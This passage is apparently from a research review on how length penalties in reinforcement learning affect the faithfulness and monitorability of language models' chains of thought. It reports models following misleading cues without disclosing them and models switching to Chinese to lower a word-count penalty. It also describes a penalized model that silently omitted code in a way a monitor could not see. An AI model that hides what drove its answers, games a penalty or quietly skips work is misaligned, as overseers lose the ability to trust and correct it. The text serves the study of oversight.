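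Even with these defences, developers still need to examine what the trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing outputs with and without the correction, using either a short training run or the best of several sampled responses. The developer should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the comparison with a second reference policy from a different model family. The judge that measures quality should not share the trained reward's criteria, since it would then miss the same flaws.

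So far, the evidence for this procedure comes mainly from simulation. The paper applied the classification to eight settings, with 50 runs each and 100,000 simulated preferences per run, and the label was correct every time. The true reward and the full list of spurious features were known in those simulations. The paper's experiment with a length penalty tracked confidence, accuracy and sycophancy, but it used only one reference policy and had to treat accuracy on trivia questions as a stand-in for the true reward.

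## Does shorter reasoning still show how the model reached its answer?

People can check a model by reading its chain of thought or having a second model, called a monitor, read it. The reasoning may reveal a shortcut or a misleading hint that the answer alone wouldn't. A length penalty could remove such passages. Under a verifiable reward, a sentence such as "I'll pick C because the user seems to want it" adds tokens without increasing the reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that training shapes reasoning to help produce a high-scoring output, so the reasoning may lose information that matters only to a monitor.

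In the broadest test so far, penalized reasoning usually became less useful for predicting the model's other answers. The reasoning still revealed most outside influences on the model, except when it had a very tight token budget.

### Two ways to score a chain of thought

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they test whether the reasoning helps predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed an early version of this test, in which a person reads an explanation and predicts the model's answers to new inputs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a version from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which other language models make the predictions.

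Suppose a model judges whether a patient has diabetes. A predictor sees the patient's description and the model's answer, then guesses the model's answer for a similar patient. It guesses once without the model's reasoning and once with it. The score is

faithfulness = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For Qwen3-8B before any length training, predictors were right 68.3% of the time without the reasoning and 77.8% with it. That is a gain of 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, a score of 29.8%. The models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, so even ordinary reasoning leaves most of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected.

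Monitorability is a narrower property. It is whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can tell that a particular influence changed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take their measure of it from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Researchers add a cue to the question, such as a colleague's mistaken opinion, and the monitor judges whether the cue affected the answer.

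We can't be sure that the cue caused any single answer, since the model might have given that answer anyway. Suppose a model picks the cued option 20% of the time without the cue and 50% of the time with it. The cue then accounts for at least 30 of those 50 points, or 60% of the cued answers. A monitor that flags 60% of the cued answers gets full credit for detection, and one that flags 45% gets 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. To penalize false alarms, the measure multiplies this figure by the geometric mean of two rates: how often the monitor correctly flags nothing when there is no cue, and how often it correctly flags nothing when the cue is present but the model gives another answer. If both rates are 95%, the score is 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71. A monitor that flags every response, or none, scores 0.

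A chain of thought can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it may mention a user's opinion without making clear how the model weighs evidence in similar cases.

### Faithfulness under three penalties

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on about 2,200 competition maths problems. They used three methods described earlier: truncation at a fixed limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and *Kimi k1.5*'s reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. They tested the target-length policies at budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes 15 settings in all. The faithfulness scores combine seven tasks, such as predicting a patient's diagnosis or whether an employee will leave:

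| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Truncation | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Length relative to the group | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. It did not fall significantly with truncation on Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, or with the group-relative reward and the 512-token target on Qwen3-8B. The group-relative reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, while the model's faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap, so this gain is less certain than the larger losses in the table.

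The 15 settings are also not fully independent, because each target-length policy appears three times, with the same weights but a different budget in the prompt. Olmo3-7B barely responded to the budget, averaging 1,231 tokens on MATH500 when asked for 512 and 1,422 when asked for 3,000, so its three target-length scores are nearly repeats of the same test. If we count trained policies instead, faithfulness fell for all three models under the target-length method (at least at some budgets), for two under the group-relative reward, and for one under truncation.

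Length alone doesn't explain the results. On Qwen3-8B, the target-length policy was less faithful with a 3,000-token target than with a 512-token one. The most faithful Qwen3-8B policy wrote about 350 tokens per response, while Olmo3-7B with the 3,000-token target wrote nearly three times as much and lost 18 points.

### Less consistent answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the loss to models answering less consistently. If a model answers the same question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time, however informative the reasoning is. To calculate the resulting ceiling on faithfulness, they sampled ten answers to each related question and found the score a predictor would get by always guessing the most common answer.

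For Qwen3-4B under the group-relative reward, the ceiling fell from 64.0% to 49.2%. The untrained model scored about half its ceiling. If the trained model had scored the same fraction of its ceiling, inconsistency alone would have lowered its score by 7.6 points, about 80% of the actual loss. By the same calculation, inconsistency accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell. But it accounts for only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, so less informative reasoning probably matters more there.

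On the diabetes task, Olmo3-7B's answers became less consistent with its reasoning after training with a 1,000-token target. Before training, the model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training, it answered yes for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of the prediabetic group and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed that rule reliably. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

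Shortening the reasoning can make answers more consistent. On a bank marketing task, the target-length method raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to 83–85% and its faithfulness by around 20 points. In the maths experiments described earlier, longer reasoning usually made answers more varied.

Some of the inconsistency may come from damage to the model's general ability. The 512-token target cut MATH500 accuracy from around 90% to just under 70% for all three models, while truncation and the group-relative reward lowered it by two points at most and sometimes raised it. But Qwen3-4B trained with the group-relative reward kept its maths accuracy and still lost almost ten points of faithfulness, so developers can't rely on benchmark accuracy to detect the problem.

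The reasoning itself did get worse where a small change in the input changed the answer. In one case, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, and the untrained Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second. Its reasoning for the first patient dismissed genetic risk and emphasized glucose, which led all three predictors that saw it to guess wrongly about the second. Predictors that saw only the question and answer guessed correctly. In cases like this, the untrained models' reasoning already lowered predictors' accuracy by two to three points, and length training lowered it by another three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings. These cases are a minority, but they are often the ones an auditor cares about, such as when checking whether one personal characteristic changes a decision.

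### Can a monitor still see what influenced the answer?

To test for sycophancy, Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked the models for help with a decision and included information about the user's views, either in a short profile or in material such as emails and browsing history. The monitor checked the reasoning for signs that the model had adjusted its answer to suit the user.

No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to it. Disclosing the profile's influence takes only a sentence, and the profile may also help the model decide what to write, so training may favor keeping the disclosure.

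The medical test used 150 exam questions with a cue that named a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues thought it was correct. Most penalized models lost 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The reasoning more often failed to disclose the cue's influence, in two ways. Among responses from Qwen3-8B that gave the cued answer, the share that didn't mention the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Among those from Qwen3-4B, the share that mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. Under the monitor's instructions, this also counts as a failure to disclose the influence, although a doctor reading the reasoning would at least see the colleagues' opinion mentioned.

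A model with a high monitorability score can still follow misleading cues. Training barely changed how often the user's views altered the answer, and the larger changes were all decreases. But some policies followed misleading medical cues more often after training. A claim about which diagnosis is most common raised the chance of the cued answer by 25 percentage points in the untrained Olmo3-7B and by 39 after training with the group-relative reward. After training with the 512-token target, Qwen3-4B followed the colleagues' supposed opinion more often and disclosed medical cues less often in its reasoning.

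### Earlier predictions and tests

According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Guan and colleagues are among those who suggested that shortening reasoning could remove information needed for oversight. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this in toy tasks that penalized reasoning beyond a fixed length. In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words, but some models learned to reason in Chinese. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces may count a whole sentence as one word. A model could then reduce its penalty by switching to Chinese without reasoning any less, and a monitor that reads only English couldn't follow the reasoning.

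These results are compatible. A toy task can show that it is possible for a penalty to remove information a monitor needs, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The word-count result shows no consistent harm, but it covers only one penalty, which the policy could partly evade.

### When the scoring rule reverses the result

Arora and Zanette tested their penalty by adding hints such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning contained words like "Stanford" or "professor". For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share that did was 62% before the penalty, and 58%, 48%, 52% and 52% as the penalty grew stronger. All of these shares were higher than the 30% for an instruction-tuned model that doesn't reason at length.

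Luc Feron and a co-author object in the forum post *side effects of length penalty in rl* that a keyword match also counts reasoning that mentions the professor but claims to ignore the advice. They had a language model count only responses whose reasoning gave the hint as a basis for the answer. They closely reproduced the earlier figures for all but one of Arora and Zanette's models when they used a keyword-style count. Under the stricter rule, the same models disclosed the hint more often as the penalty increased.

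The share also rose when they trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with the same type of penalty. Short responses tend to disclose hints more often, but the penalized Qwen model still disclosed more hints when they compared responses of equal length. Length explained only about 41% of the increase at the strongest penalty, and they found no convincing explanation for the rest. The study is weak evidence that penalties generally improve disclosure, because it was a short project on small models and moving the hint to another part of the prompt changed the rates considerably. It better supports the conclusion that a reported decline can depend on how researchers count a disclosure.

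### A larger model, and a partial repair

Anwar and colleagues trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a length penalty on correct answers. A language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained every step needed to reach the output, and again on whether a person could follow it. The geometric mean of the two scores fell on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and 3.48 after 200. It also fell from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

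The scores fell steadily but stayed high. They measure how complete and readable the reasoning looks, not whether it caused the answer. Anwar and colleagues also checked whether any passage changed the probability of the model's final answer by a set amount. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of chains of thought with at least one such passage fell from 41.9% to 37.4%, although the average chain had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the share may not really have fallen.

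They then trained the shortened model with a reward for informative reasoning:

reward = log(P(output given its own reasoning) / average P(output given each sampled chain of thought)) / output length

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the chains of thought sampled for that prompt. The ratio is 4, so the reasoning gets a positive reward. Vague reasoning that would fit any output has a ratio near 1 and gets almost no reward. Training also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, to discourage it from giving words private meanings.

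On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56.3% of the lost score while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME maths problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost score and kept 72.5% of the savings.

### Which penalties hide the reason for an answer?

In the medical test, monitorability depended more on how much the reasoning had been shortened relative to the starting model's than on its length in tokens. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than the truncation-trained Qwen3-8B, but its monitorability score was 0.49, against 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. The target-length policy for Qwen3-4B lost little monitorability with the 3,000-token budget and much more with the 512-token one. Both budgets used the same weights, so much of the loss came from requesting very short reasoning at the time of use.

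The form of the penalty seems to matter too. On a general knowledge benchmark, Qwen3-4B's average output fell from 2,221 tokens to 490 after training with the group-relative reward and to 399 with the 512-token target. Despite these similar reductions, Lewis-Lim and colleagues report a large loss on medical cues only for the 512-token target. Feron and a co-author also cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length, using a penalty on correct answers, and saw more disclosure. A target pushes the model to stop near a set length even when it needs more reasoning, whereas these other penalties compare a response with others to the same problem. That could explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the methods at matched lengths on the same test.

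How much shorter reasoning shows also depends on whether the task requires the model to write the relevant information down. A correct answer to a hard maths problem usually needs written working, so a policy trained with a length penalty on correct answers is still rewarded for keeping it. But a model can follow a misleading medical cue without mentioning it, so removing the mention saves tokens without changing the answer.

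Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily show more of how the model reached its answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer responses during training can reduce gains in monitorability even when it improves performance. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), removing every step classed as inefficient changed answer accuracy by at most half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tuning for both faithfulness and efficiency improved both measures compared with standard fine-tuning. So some reasoning can be removed without making the rest less faithful, but a plain length penalty doesn't select which parts to remove.

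### Agents remain untested

None of these experiments shows how a length penalty affects oversight of agents on long tasks, where a monitor would look for hidden objectives or unauthorized actions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that adds a hidden harmful task to an ordinary one. But even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough for a test, and the team could train only smaller ones.

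A model trained with a length penalty may not mention in its reasoning a decision that affects its answer. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a heavily penalized Qwen3-4B was asked to move one method out of a class and return all the code, but it often stopped before copying the methods after that one. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method needed editing, the model completed the task as well as before, so the omissions were fairly harmless. However, a language model that read the chain of thought couldn't detect them, because the reasoning didn't mention the decision to leave code out.
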